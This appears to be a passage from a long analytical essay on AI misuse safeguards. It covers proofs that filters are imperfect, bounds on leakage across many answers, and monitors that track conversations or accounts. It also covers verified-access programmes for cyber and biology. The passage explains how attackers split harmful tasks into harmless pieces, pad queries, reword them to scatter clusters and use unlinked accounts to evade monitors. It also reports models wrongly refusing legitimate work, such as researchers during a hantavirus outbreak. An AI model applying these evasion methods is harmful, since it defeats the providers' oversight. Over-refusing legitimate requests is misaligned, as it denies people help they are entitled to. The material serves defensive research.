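Several papers offer mathematical proofs that filters can't be perfect. *LLM Censorship*, the 2023 paper that introduced mosaic prompts, has two. The first relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Behaving as malware is one example, so no filter can correctly classify every program a chatbot might write as malware or not. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

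Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text and a filter that sees both the prompt and the answer. They show that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that do harm when run does not. Any filter that catches all such harmful programs must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

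Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in practice, since they may involve texts that no model is likely to write. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate and doesn't show that filters are ineffective. They conclude that a rule about outputs should specify an acceptable error rate for a given use and a given adversary. They also warn against treating every extra refusal as a gain in safety, because the blocked information may include a warning or a remedy.

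The second proof in *LLM Censorship* applies even when answers have a maximum length. Suppose a filter at the bakery reads only the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot writes, "The weather is lovely today." The customer may have given the chatbot a private code in which that sentence stands for the rye recipe. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any code the user specifies, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it. The filter has no access to the reader's codes, so it can't determine whether the sentence is forbidden.

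Now suppose that the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Choose a permitted text x and a forbidden text y. There is some code g that turns y into x, so that

g(y) = x.

A reader who can reverse g can recover y from x, so the filter should have forbidden x. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a filter that reads only the output must either forbid everything or permit everything.

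The result is less damaging than it sounds. If a code makes one remark about the weather stand for a whole recipe, the code has to contain the recipe, so a customer who could write it would already know the recipe. A useful code must work on texts the customer hasn't seen, as an ordinary cipher does, but the output of a simple cipher usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse. The customer also has to explain the code to the chatbot. A filter that reads the prompt beside the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, may detect the explanation, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result about outputs doesn't cover such a filter. They reply that a prompt can contain a program whose effect nobody can predict without running it, which leads back to Rice's theorem. But a filter can refuse prompts it can't interpret, though it would then refuse more harmless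 ones.

A filter that reads the prompt isn't guaranteed to work either. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that it takes a long computation to open. If a prompt hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can open it and obey. A much faster filter can't tell that prompt from an innocent one, provided the puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe. Another theorem in the paper covers filters that see both the prompt and the answer and run for longer than the model.

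Real classifiers do use much less compute than the models they guard. The models in these proofs are less realistic because someone has to build them to misbehave in this particular way, and Ball and colleagues admit they are contrived. They answer that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn into real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their proofs concern filters that work from outside the model, so they don't rule out a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

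None of these proofs directly supports the argument about recombination, which doesn't depend on a filter making mistakes. Amer and colleagues explicitly leave mosaic prompts out of their analysis.

### A limit on leaked information

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* has theorems that do apply to combined answers. In it, Glukhov and colleagues propose that developers set a limit on leakage, their measure of how much an attacker learns. For a given restricted question, a safeguard meets an information censorship bound of ε over k answers if

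expected leakage after k answers ≤ ε

for every choice of k questions and for every attacker in the group the developer is guarding against, whatever that attacker already believes.

A stateless safeguard can enforce a limit only on one answer at a time. If each answer leaks at most ε in expectation, then

expected leakage after k answers ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another once the restricted answer is fixed. If they are independent in this sense, D is zero and leakage can't exceed kε. Take a question with four options and a limit of 0.05 nats per answer. Twelve answers could leak up to 0.6 nats, which corresponds to a rise in confidence from 25% to about 64%. To stay within the same total over 1,000 answers, the safeguard would have to hold each one to 0.0006 nats.

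The payroll example shows why D matters. The average salary of all ten employees reveals little about the director's pay, and the average of the other nine may reveal nothing, so both could meet a strict limit. But once the director's salary is fixed, either average determines the other, so D is large and the theorem guarantees very little. The simple total of kε therefore fits separate hints about one fact, but not pieces that reveal the secret only when combined.

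Glukhov and colleagues also describe a safeguard that meets the limit for a single answer by refusing at random. It gives the model's real answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1),

where L is the most that one answer could be expected to leak. If L is 0.5 nats and ε is 0.05, the service answers one request in ten and gives a harmless refusal to the rest. If refusals are worth nothing to honest users who ask these questions, they get a tenth of the benefit they would get from an unprotected model.

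A better safeguard might waste less, but there is a limit for all of them. An honest user's expected gain in information can't exceed

ε + H(U | A) + G.

U is what the honest user wants to know, and A is the restricted answer. H(U | A) is the uncertainty about U that remains once A is known. G is how much the response teaches an attacker about answers that aren't restricted. The limit uses the lowest combined value of H(U | A) and G across all restricted questions and attackers. If a student wants the same fact as an attacker, H(U | A) is zero, and unless G is large, the student can learn hardly more than the attacker is allowed to. If the student's question is unrelated, H(U | A) is large and the limit hardly matters.

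No developer could calculate these quantities for a real chatbot, because that would require knowing what every possible attacker already believes. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the trade-off arises where honest users and attackers want the same knowledge. Making a classifier more accurate does not remove that overlap.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument gives fairly good support to the weak conclusion that no safeguard around a subject can be completely secure if the model remains useful in neighbouring subjects. It assumes that the parts of a harmful task have uses outside the subject, that the safeguard allows requests for them, and that users can combine the answers elsewhere. It also assumes that false refusals matter enough to keep the developer from blocking everything. Only one person needs the skill to succeed, however many attempts it takes.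 The conclusion has exceptions, because a developer can close every route by reliably blocking a step they all need.

The strong conclusion, that domain safeguards do little, requires all five premises to hold for the attackers who matter in practice. There must be no bottleneck that the developer can easily block, and those attackers must be able to join the pieces and have the resources for the attempts. False refusals must also stop the developer before it has closed the useful routes. The conclusion further requires the remaining route to give attackers about as much uplift as the one the safeguard closed, which none of the five premises implies. The BSD results suggest that a remaining route may be worth very little to an attacker who already has a good open model.

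A safeguard that some people get around can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose 100 people would attempt a project with an unguarded model, each with a 10% chance of success. About ten would succeed. If safeguards make 80 of them give up and halve the chances of the rest, the expected number of successes falls to one. That removes nine tenths of the expected harm, though a single success may still be a catastrophe.

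The claim that attackers move their effort to the open route lies between these two conclusions. It depends mainly on whether attempts take little effort and teach attackers something, and it is plausible wherever they do. But recombination may not be the easiest route. An attacker who can easily jailbreak another model, such as Grok 4.5, has little reason to spend weeks collecting harmless answers from Claude.

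### One fact or a long procedure

Some secrets consist of a single fact, such as the answer to a future quiz question. If nobody can work out the fact from other knowledge, an attacker can't obtain it by recombining the answers to harmless queries. The developer can treat the fact as a bottleneck and filter it out of the training data without removing much else. However, a single successful jailbreak reveals the whole secret, and anyone who hears it can pass it on in a sentence.

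The director's salary is also one fact, but it follows from two permitted averages by simple arithmetic. A short secret is safe from recombination only if the permitted answers don't imply it.

A long procedure leaks more easily, because most of its steps are probably in textbooks and ordinary users ask about them. But an attacker needs nearly all the steps to be right. If a procedure has 20 steps and each recombined answer is correct 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are correct is

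0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

assuming the errors are independent. If each answer is correct 90% of the time, the chance is only 12%. An expert will notice and correct many of the errors, so they protect mainly against novices. The developer also needs to withhold only one essential step and can choose the one that ordinary users will miss least.

Real domains mix isolated facts with knowledge that a model can work out from other information. The location of an unknown flaw in a program is a single fact, but a model that reads code well can find it if the code is public. Producing a pathogen is a long procedure, and some of its steps depend on isolated experimental facts. A developer that withholds those facts can block the procedure even if the model explains the rest of the biology, unless the attacker can find the facts elsewhere.

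## Monitors that look across many requests

A better classifier of single requests can't expose recombination, because an attacker may ask for one piece of a harmful task in the same words as an ordinary user. The harm comes from combining that answer with others the attacker has. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests, so it can take those other answers into account.

A record can also turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker collecting pieces, and a certain kind of odd question is 1.5 times as common among attackers as among other users. One such question barely changes the odds that a user is an attacker. If the questions are independent, ten from one user multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, but the chance that the user is an attacker is still below 1%. Twenty multiply the odds by about 3,300 and raise the chance to roughly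 one in four. The provider can only make this calculation if it knows that the twenty questions came from the same person.

### How much one request reveals

Brown and colleagues measured how well a classifier recognises a piece without seeing earlier requests. They used BSD, their set of biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, and WMDP, whose questions the same models answer. They split questions from both sets into pieces and also turned them into jailbreak prompts, then had Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open safety classifier, score each prompt by itself.

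The results are reported as AUC, the area under a curve that plots a classifier's detection rate against its false-alarm rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Classifier | AUC for pieces | AUC for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
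| After training on examples of the attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The classifier had an unusual advantage because the same small model had written both its training examples and the test prompts. Even so, it ranked the wrong prompt higher in about a quarter of the pairs of pieces.

Some of that 0.76 may come from careless wording, because the small model wrote pieces of especially harmful questions and may have left traces of the original questions in them. A more careful attacker could remove those traces and still get the same answers.

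### A record for each user

Brown and colleagues then let the classifier see a user's earlier queries, assuming the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one account. Their simplest monitor reads the user's most recent queries, up to about 100. It works when half of them are harmful, but an attacker can defeat it by asking enough ordinary questions that the harmful ones are no longer among the queries it reads.

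Their improved version scores every query and keeps the 30 most suspicious in a buffer, however old they are. A language model judges from these together whether the user is an attacker. If so, the service refuses that user's later requests. With the trained Llama-Guard model as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, was worse at judging single prompts but much better at finding a pattern across 30 of them, and the buffer raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

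Padding still makes the buffer less effective. As the attacker mixes in more harmless questions, every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried produces many more false alarms when set to catch the same attackers.

### Monitors inside one conversation

Several later monitors use the history of a single conversation. The one in *THRD* (2026) judges whether the conversation as a whole shows harmful intent. It also checks some answers for possible harm, for instance late in a conversation or when the risk looks moderate, but only after the user has received them, and it uses the result at the next turn. *THRD* justifies this delay on the grounds that one partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation. However, the next turn is too late if that answer supplies the last missing piece.

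TurnGate, which Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Turn Too Late*, checks each answer before the user receives it. It tries to stop the conversation at

t* = the first turn t at which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1.

Here xₜ is the conversation so far, including the new question and the model's draft answer, and g is a harmful goal. Suff is 1 if a capable person could achieve g with the information in xₜ, and 0 otherwise. A monitor that blocks before t* refuses someone who may only be curious, and one that blocks after t* lets an attacker get enough information to achieve g. A monitor that reads only the user's questions can't locate t*, because the same questions may be safe or dangerous depending on how much detail the model has given in its answers.

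Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues in chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless dialogues use similar technical vocabulary, so TurnGate can't just learn to block jargon. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects hidden attacks substantially better than earlier monitors and rarely refuses harmless conversations. But by construction, no harmless dialogue in the data reaches t*, however much it reveals, so the data can't show how TurnGate would treat an innocent user who collects a complete set of pieces.

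If a competitor asked the bakery's chatbot about flours, resting times and oven temperatures in one conversation, TurnGate could block the third answer. But TurnGate would have only one question to evaluate at a time if the competitor opened a new conversation for each.

### Clustering requests from many accounts

Catching someone who switches accounts requires comparing requests from different users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) first shows how poorly an ordinary monitor performs without such comparisons. A weak open model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them by giving small tasks to GPT-5.2 agents that didn't know the overall goal. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read each agent's work separately caught about a fifth of these attacks, compared with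 almost all attacks that split the work within one conversation.

One such monitor first gives each request an ordinary suspicion score. It then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from any account. Once a cluster holds enough suspicious activity from different sessions, a language model reads its most suspicious requests alongside the new one and decides whether to refuse the new one. Few requests reach this step, so the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

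The researchers hid attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Real attacks are surely much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and with a 1.47% false-alarm rate the monitor would interrupt 147,000 of every ten million harmless conversations.

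Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several clusters, and the researchers changed the design to make this harder. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though the researchers hadn't designed it to. People developing a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it under new accounts, and those variants end up in the same cluster.

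### Searching for a shared purpose

Clustering works best when the questions resemble one another, but questions from one project may have little in common. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and a search for similar meanings wouldn't connect the three. Two further designs train an embedding model to place questions close together if they serve the same goal.

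*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider cannot reliably tell who sent a request. The system compares each new request with every earlier one the service has received. If the new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision, so that common harmless questions don't keep triggering blocks. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the request's apparent purpose is close enough to that of any earlier one.

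When harmful goals were split into pieces, TwinGate blocked at least one piece for more than 76% of the goals, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so an attacker would typically get one or two answers first. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Its success rate against TwinGate rose to 18% when it could use TwinGate's weights to disguise its requests.

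On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would wrongly block up to 20,000 of them, compared with about 5,000 refusals of all kinds for Anthropic's probe-based system. The harmless requests in the test also came from general collections of instructions, so probably few of them asked for what the attackers wanted. That makes them easier to tell apart from attacks than a biologist's requests would be from those of someone imitating a biologist.

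Liao and colleagues designed a cross-session retrieval defence in which a small search model finds past requests that may serve the same goal as the new one, and a language model then judges the whole group. When the researchers reworded the questions, the search model found about 65% of the related ones among its top ten results. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters recognised 50% of the harmful goals when it read one retrieved question and 77% when it read five.

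Liao and colleagues also tested the search in a bank of 50,000 queries from real chatbot users. The top result shared the new question's goal 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 77.2% when they added five similar-looking questions with different goals for each search. With further competing goals in the bank, the search models they compared scored only 51% to 62% on harmful goals, compared with 88% to 96% on harmless ones. Unrelated traffic had little effect. They present their method as a way to sort requests for review, and acknowledge that it would require providers to store and search sensitive histories.

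*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks that take several turns, recommends reporting what a monitor can observe and how early the harmful goal becomes identifiable. The designs differ mainly in what they can observe:

| Monitor | History it uses | What the attacker must do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| BSD's buffer | One user's most suspicious queries | Keep using one account |
| *THRD* | One conversation, with the answers already sent | Ask for the pieces in one conversation |
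| TurnGate | One conversation, with the answer about to be sent | Ask for the pieces in one conversation |
| Clustering monitor | Similar activity from all accounts | Send requests that resemble one another |
| TwinGate | All requests, without user details | Send requests with a recognisable common purpose |
| Cross-session retrieval | A bank of past requests | Send requests with a recognisable common purpose |

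### Identical traffic, different people

Monitors that look across accounts have the most trouble when ordinary users want the same pieces as an attacker. Sun and colleagues study this case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by comparing the attacker's requests with ordinary users' requests for the same pieces (matched benign requests).

A provider can record what people ask, in what order and from which accounts. It can also group requests that share an account or show similar timing and routing. But it can't observe who puts the answers together afterwards. If three accounts with no visible link ask the bakery's chatbot about its flours, its resting times and its oven temperature, the bakery's log is the same whether they belong to three home bakers or to one competitor who combines the answers.

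Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can use the log to tell these situations apart. If the same monitor runs in both with the same random choices, it makes the same decision on the first request, because that request is identical. It then has the same history when the second request arrives, so it makes the same decision again, and so on to the end. If it allows all three answers, the competitor gets the recipe in one situation and nobody gets it in the other. More computing power doesn't help. Reading the model's draft answers or internal activity doesn't reveal who shares the answers either, because these are also identical in both situations.

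A monitor can still work well if ordinary users rarely want the pieces or ask for them in a different pattern, because the proof doesn't show that attackers' traffic usually looks like everyone else's. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate what must be given up for protection under different assumptions about ordinary users. They generously assume that the monitor can identify exactly which piece each request would provide.

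### The price of blocking one piece

Suppose the attacker tries only once to get each piece, and nothing in the log distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched benign ones. To block the attacker's request with a 30% probability, the monitor must then block each matched benign request with the same probability. It only has to do this for one piece, because the attacker needs them all. Choosing the piece that the fewest ordinary users request keeps the number of blocked benign requests lowest.

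For each task, count the matched benign requests for its least-wanted piece, and let D be the total of these counts over all tasks. If the monitor blocks B matched benign requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee across all the tasks is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

A monitor could reach this limit by making a single random choice that applies to all users. With probability B/D it blocks the chosen piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

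Sun and colleagues' main set has 91 tasks made of 365 pieces. If each piece has one matched benign request, D is 91. Stopping every attack means blocking 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9%. A monitor that may block only 1% of them, an average of 3.65 requests, leaves the attacker with a success rate of

1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 0.96.

If ordinary users often ask for every piece of a task, a monitor can't block any piece without also refusing many benign requests. When Sun and colleagues used all the matched benign requests they had collected, between 10 and 53 for each piece, full protection meant blocking 17.5% of them.

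### Retries

An attacker can reword a blocked request or send it from a new account. Ordinary users also try again when a monitor wrongly blocks them, which creates more requests for it to block. If everyone may try up to R times, the limit becomes

attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β])).

β is the share of matched benign requests, including retries, that the monitor blocks. The constant d is the share of ordinary users' original requests that it would have to refuse completely to stop every attack. With d = 0.0506 and β = 1%, the attacker's success rate with one attempt is

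1 − 0.01 / 0.0506 ≈ 0.802,

and with up to sixteen attempts for each piece it is

1 − 0.01 / (0.0506 × 15.85) ≈ 0.988.

This value of d matches the median of 800 simulated ways of distributing the matched benign requests among recognisable groups of users. Attack success depends heavily on the grouping. With one attempt, it was 36% at the 5th percentile of these simulations and 91% at the 95th.

The estimated effect of retries depends on how one counts the harm to ordinary users. The formula counts every blocked attempt, so refusing one person sixteen times counts as sixteen blocks. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts a request once, and only if all attempts at it fail. If f is the share of ordinary users' requests that never succeed, the limit is 1 − f/d, and the number of retries no longer matters. A provider willing to refuse 1% of these requests permanently could therefore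 hold attack success at 80% even with sixteen attempts. Blocks would make up a larger share of matched benign traffic, about 14%, because the refused users would keep trying.

But to achieve this, the monitor would have to recognise the same piece in every rewording. Real monitors are less consistent, and attackers can learn where they fail. In another simulation, an attacker who recorded only which requests got through, and adjusted the wording and accounts to match, reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who stuck to one approach. The monitor can't learn from its blocks in the same way, because a block doesn't show whether the person behind the request was an attacker.

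### When ordinary users are recognisable

If the bakery's regular customers always asked about flours from the same accounts, while the competitor used a new account for every question, the bakery could simply answer the regulars and refuse strangers.

In Sun and colleagues' most favourable simulation, a rule of this kind stopped every attack that made only one attempt, along with about 0.8% of matched benign requests. When all the ordinary users also arrived under new accounts, the same protection meant stopping 17.5% of benign requests. The users asked the same things in both cases, so the whole difference came from how recognisable they were.

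This advantage shrinks as the attacker retries. If the monitor is allowed to block 1% of matched benign requests, attack success in the favourable case rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. A patient attacker could presumably also build up an ordinary history on each account before sending the requests the attack needs.

### Testing real monitors on matched requests

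To compare real monitors with the ideal one the formulas describe, Sun and colleagues built small programming tasks with unauthorised purposes and ran them only in a sandbox. A task qualified if commercial models refused it when given the whole task, a local model with its refusals removed couldn't complete it alone, and the local model could complete it with a commercial model's answers to the pieces. Of 491 candidates, 262 qualified.

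The researchers then had language models rewrite the attacker's requests to fit innocent settings. They kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's piece. Each piece of the 91 tasks in the main set had at least ten such requests, for a total of 11,393. The researchers also collected 1.5 million ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested eight monitors, including adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor, on 21 tasks kept out of training. Each monitor could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The best monitor within both limits was a cumulative one, which judges each request alongside a summary of related earlier requests. Single-attempt attacks succeeded against it 97.64% of the time. Three others did slightly better, with attacks succeeding about 94% to 95% of the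 time, but they exceeded the 1% limit. The remaining four stopped no attacks.

Five of the eight monitors could tell requests for pieces from unrelated traffic with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. But all eight did about the same as guessing, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54, at telling the attacker's requests from matched benign ones. Most had scored much higher on this until the researchers deleted a stock introduction that made the benign requests easy to identify.

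Sun and colleagues also tried a monitor with an exact list of which request provides which piece, but the list didn't remove the trade-off between missing attacks and blocking benign requests. With one record for the whole service, the monitor stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of matched benign requests. With a separate record for each recognisable user, it blocked no ordinary users, but attackers who used a new account for each piece always succeeded.

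### How far the result reaches

The experiment uses only synthetic programming tasks, none involving biology. Language models wrote the matched benign requests, so these can't show how often real users want such pieces or whether they return under the same accounts. The frequency matters because, with only one matched benign request for each of the attacker's requests, the cumulative monitor held single attempts on tasks from unfamiliar families to a 40% success rate, though five attempts raised it to 84%. Sun and colleagues also assume that attackers can obtain accounts the provider can't link to each other, and don't measure how hard that is.

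The monitors were weaker than those a large developer could build. The language models that judged requests had only 2 billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. In almost every matched benign request, the question came after that point. TwinGate's input was also cut short, although a repaired version still blocked nothing within the two caps. The 97.64% is therefore a poor guide to how the best possible monitor would perform. If their assumptions about ordinary users hold, the theorems are stronger evidence because they cover any monitor that works only from the provider's log.

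The 1% cap is also a choice. In one of the simulated traffic mixtures, matched benign requests made up only 0.061% of all harmless requests. Blocking a quarter of them let the monitor with the exact list stop every attack, and would have affected about 0.016% of harmless traffic, or some 1,600 requests out of ten million. Sun and colleagues object that this way of counting makes a monitor that seriously burdens users look harmless, and the blocks would all fall on the few people who need those answers. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so at least one developer has temporarily accepted a much heavier burden on one group of users. The exact list is a bigger obstacle, because nobody has one for every way of dividing a real biological project.

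### What the earlier monitors can still do

The theorems don't contradict the earlier successes. TurnGate and the per-user buffer did well because they had access to the history in which the attacker collected the answers. The cross-account monitors did well because the attackers' requests resembled one another more than they resembled anyone else's. Where either condition holds, there is no reason to expect the monitors that rely on it to stop working.

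Many people who misuse a model probably meet one of these conditions. Livelsberger sent ChatGPT a burst of questions about explosions that even a monitor that kept only a short history should have flagged. Skilled attackers can also leave evidence that links their requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues point out that Anthropic identified the Chinese espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

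To avoid all of these monitors, an attacker has to spread the questions over accounts that the provider can't connect, word each question as an ordinary user would, and keep doing both after every block. The difficulty depends largely on how easily one person can open many accounts.

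## Verified users, linked accounts and costly attempts

Some safeguards use information from outside the conversation, such as proof of identity, a professional certificate or a payment record. An attacker who copies an immunology student's question word for word would find it harder to copy the student's passport or university post. A provider can use this information to answer one person and refuse another who asks the same question. Requiring it can also make new accounts so difficult or expensive to open that an attacker can't keep starting again.

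### One question, two answers

In 2025, Wybitul proposed access controls that by default refuse any request whose harmfulness depends on who is asking. Experts divide a domain into categories and choose a credential for each. When the model answers, the system identifies the category and checks whether the user holds the credential. A vaccine designer with a biosafety certificate would get an answer to the question about antibodies, while the student would get a message naming the required certificate. If the category is unclear, the system can let the model write the answer but log the exchange more fully and review the answer before releasing it.

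A classifier could identify the category, but Wybitul also suggests using a removable module as the trigger. When a question calls for virology, the model activates its virology module. A separate mechanism detects the activation, checks the user's credentials in a database and stops the model if they are missing. An attacker who found a wording that kept the module inactive would also lose access to the knowledge stored there. A classifier lacks this advantage, because a capable model may understand a disguised request that a weaker classifier misses.

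Nobody has tested this design, which Wybitul describes as entirely theoretical. It also covers only the knowledge in the module. If the model can answer from the general biology in the rest of its weights, the module stays inactive and the system never checks the user. An unverified user could therefore still obtain pieces from neighbouring subjects.

The direct cost of verifying users looks small, at less than $2 per user for a one-time identity check. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude system that required verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would be 85,000 requests, most of them from biologists and medical students.

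If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, but people can still recombine the answers it already gives to everyone. To hinder recombination, it has to require credentials for some of those answers, which makes them harder for ordinary users to get as well.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Developers have gone furthest with verified access in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, although defenders need the same abilities as attackers. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers, each of which includes its Mythos models. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two:

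| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
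| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, but normally not on the strongest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must run background checks, control its staff's devices and show evidence of its testing work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. When Fable 5 came back in July, Katie Moussouris complained that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Defense Access partly addresses her complaint, because a lone maintainer of open-source software can now apply and should hear back in about two days.

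Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. It also requires data retention to look for misuse, but an organisation with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an approved user turns it on, and bars customers from reselling it or sharing it with outsiders.

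ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's test of its tiers, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations five times per tier. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 attempts (68%), about the same as with no safeguards.

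The classifiers gave no protection against a dishonest Red Team user on these tasks, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring. The four successes under Defense Access are also a concern, because that tier is the easiest to join.

The benefits may be large. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, before the new tiers existed. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, who categorized their findings in different ways. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the partners would have found with a public model.

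OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the model's responses differ by access level. When asked to demonstrate how someone could exploit a published flaw, the ordinary model refused and offered defensive help. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but declined to run it against a live system. The most permissive version, for specialised testers, wrote a tool for attacking live systems and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI writes that wider access will require more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission; an identity check establishes only who the user is.

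### Biology and the hantavirus case

Verified access to biology is newer and much narrower. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1 for research and development while its other safeguards stay on. At release, Anthropic offered the model only to a set of US organisations. Google DeepMind also vets users who want advanced capabilities and monitors account activity, according to The Irish Times.

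Verification for one purpose doesn't carry over to another. In August 2026 Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, but biologists and chemists who subscribed still couldn't use Fable for professional research.

Dario Amodei told an audience in June that AI companies could rely on drug companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous material. Using those protocols saves work but favours large, established employers. Wybitul recognises a similar problem with biosafety certificates, which some countries don't issue, and suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one.

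Without such access, restrictions can hinder legitimate research. According to Digital Trends' summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. There seems to be no first-hand confirmation from the CDC or Anthropic, and Digital Trends doesn't say what the researchers asked or how long the problem lasted, so the harm to the public health response is unknown.

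In a briefing on May 15, the CDC (2026) discussed an outbreak linked to the ship MV Hondius and caused by the Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people. If the Journal meant this outbreak, the blocks came before Fable 5, whose biology safeguards were even broader. In the Hacker News post *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, the user pell reported that Opus 4.7 had paused a chat over a question about developing a hantavirus vaccine and offered an older model instead. One user's post is weak evidence, but it makes the Journal's account more plausible.

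The CDC would be among the easiest institutions to verify, so the case is a good argument for trusted access. It also shows why institutions need approval before an emergency. Anthropic announced the first participants in its life sciences programme only in August. Even an established programme might not help a hospital or foreign laboratory that is the first to encounter a new outbreak but has never applied for access.

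OpenAI's executives, by contrast, were reluctant to have models refuse many biology questions because health workers depend on the answers, according to the same Digital Trends article. The Decoder reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, and that some received instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. A company that can't tell these users from CDC staff has to choose between refusing legitimate questions more often and giving dangerous answers more often.

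### What a new account costs an attacker

Identity and payment checks also help a provider with linkage, which means telling that several accounts belong to one person or group. Sun and colleagues prove that traffic alone can't reveal who combines the answers, but their proof assumes that the provider can't link the attacker's accounts. If two of those accounts share a passport or a bank card, the provider can judge their requests together. Accomplices who each use their own passport still look like unrelated users, so linkage makes recombination harder to organise but doesn't rule it out.

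Better linkage also makes bans more effective. Take the 1.4% chance of success per jailbreak attempt that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. An attacker would need about 71 attempts on average for one success. If the provider detected every failure and closed an account after three, the attacker would use up about

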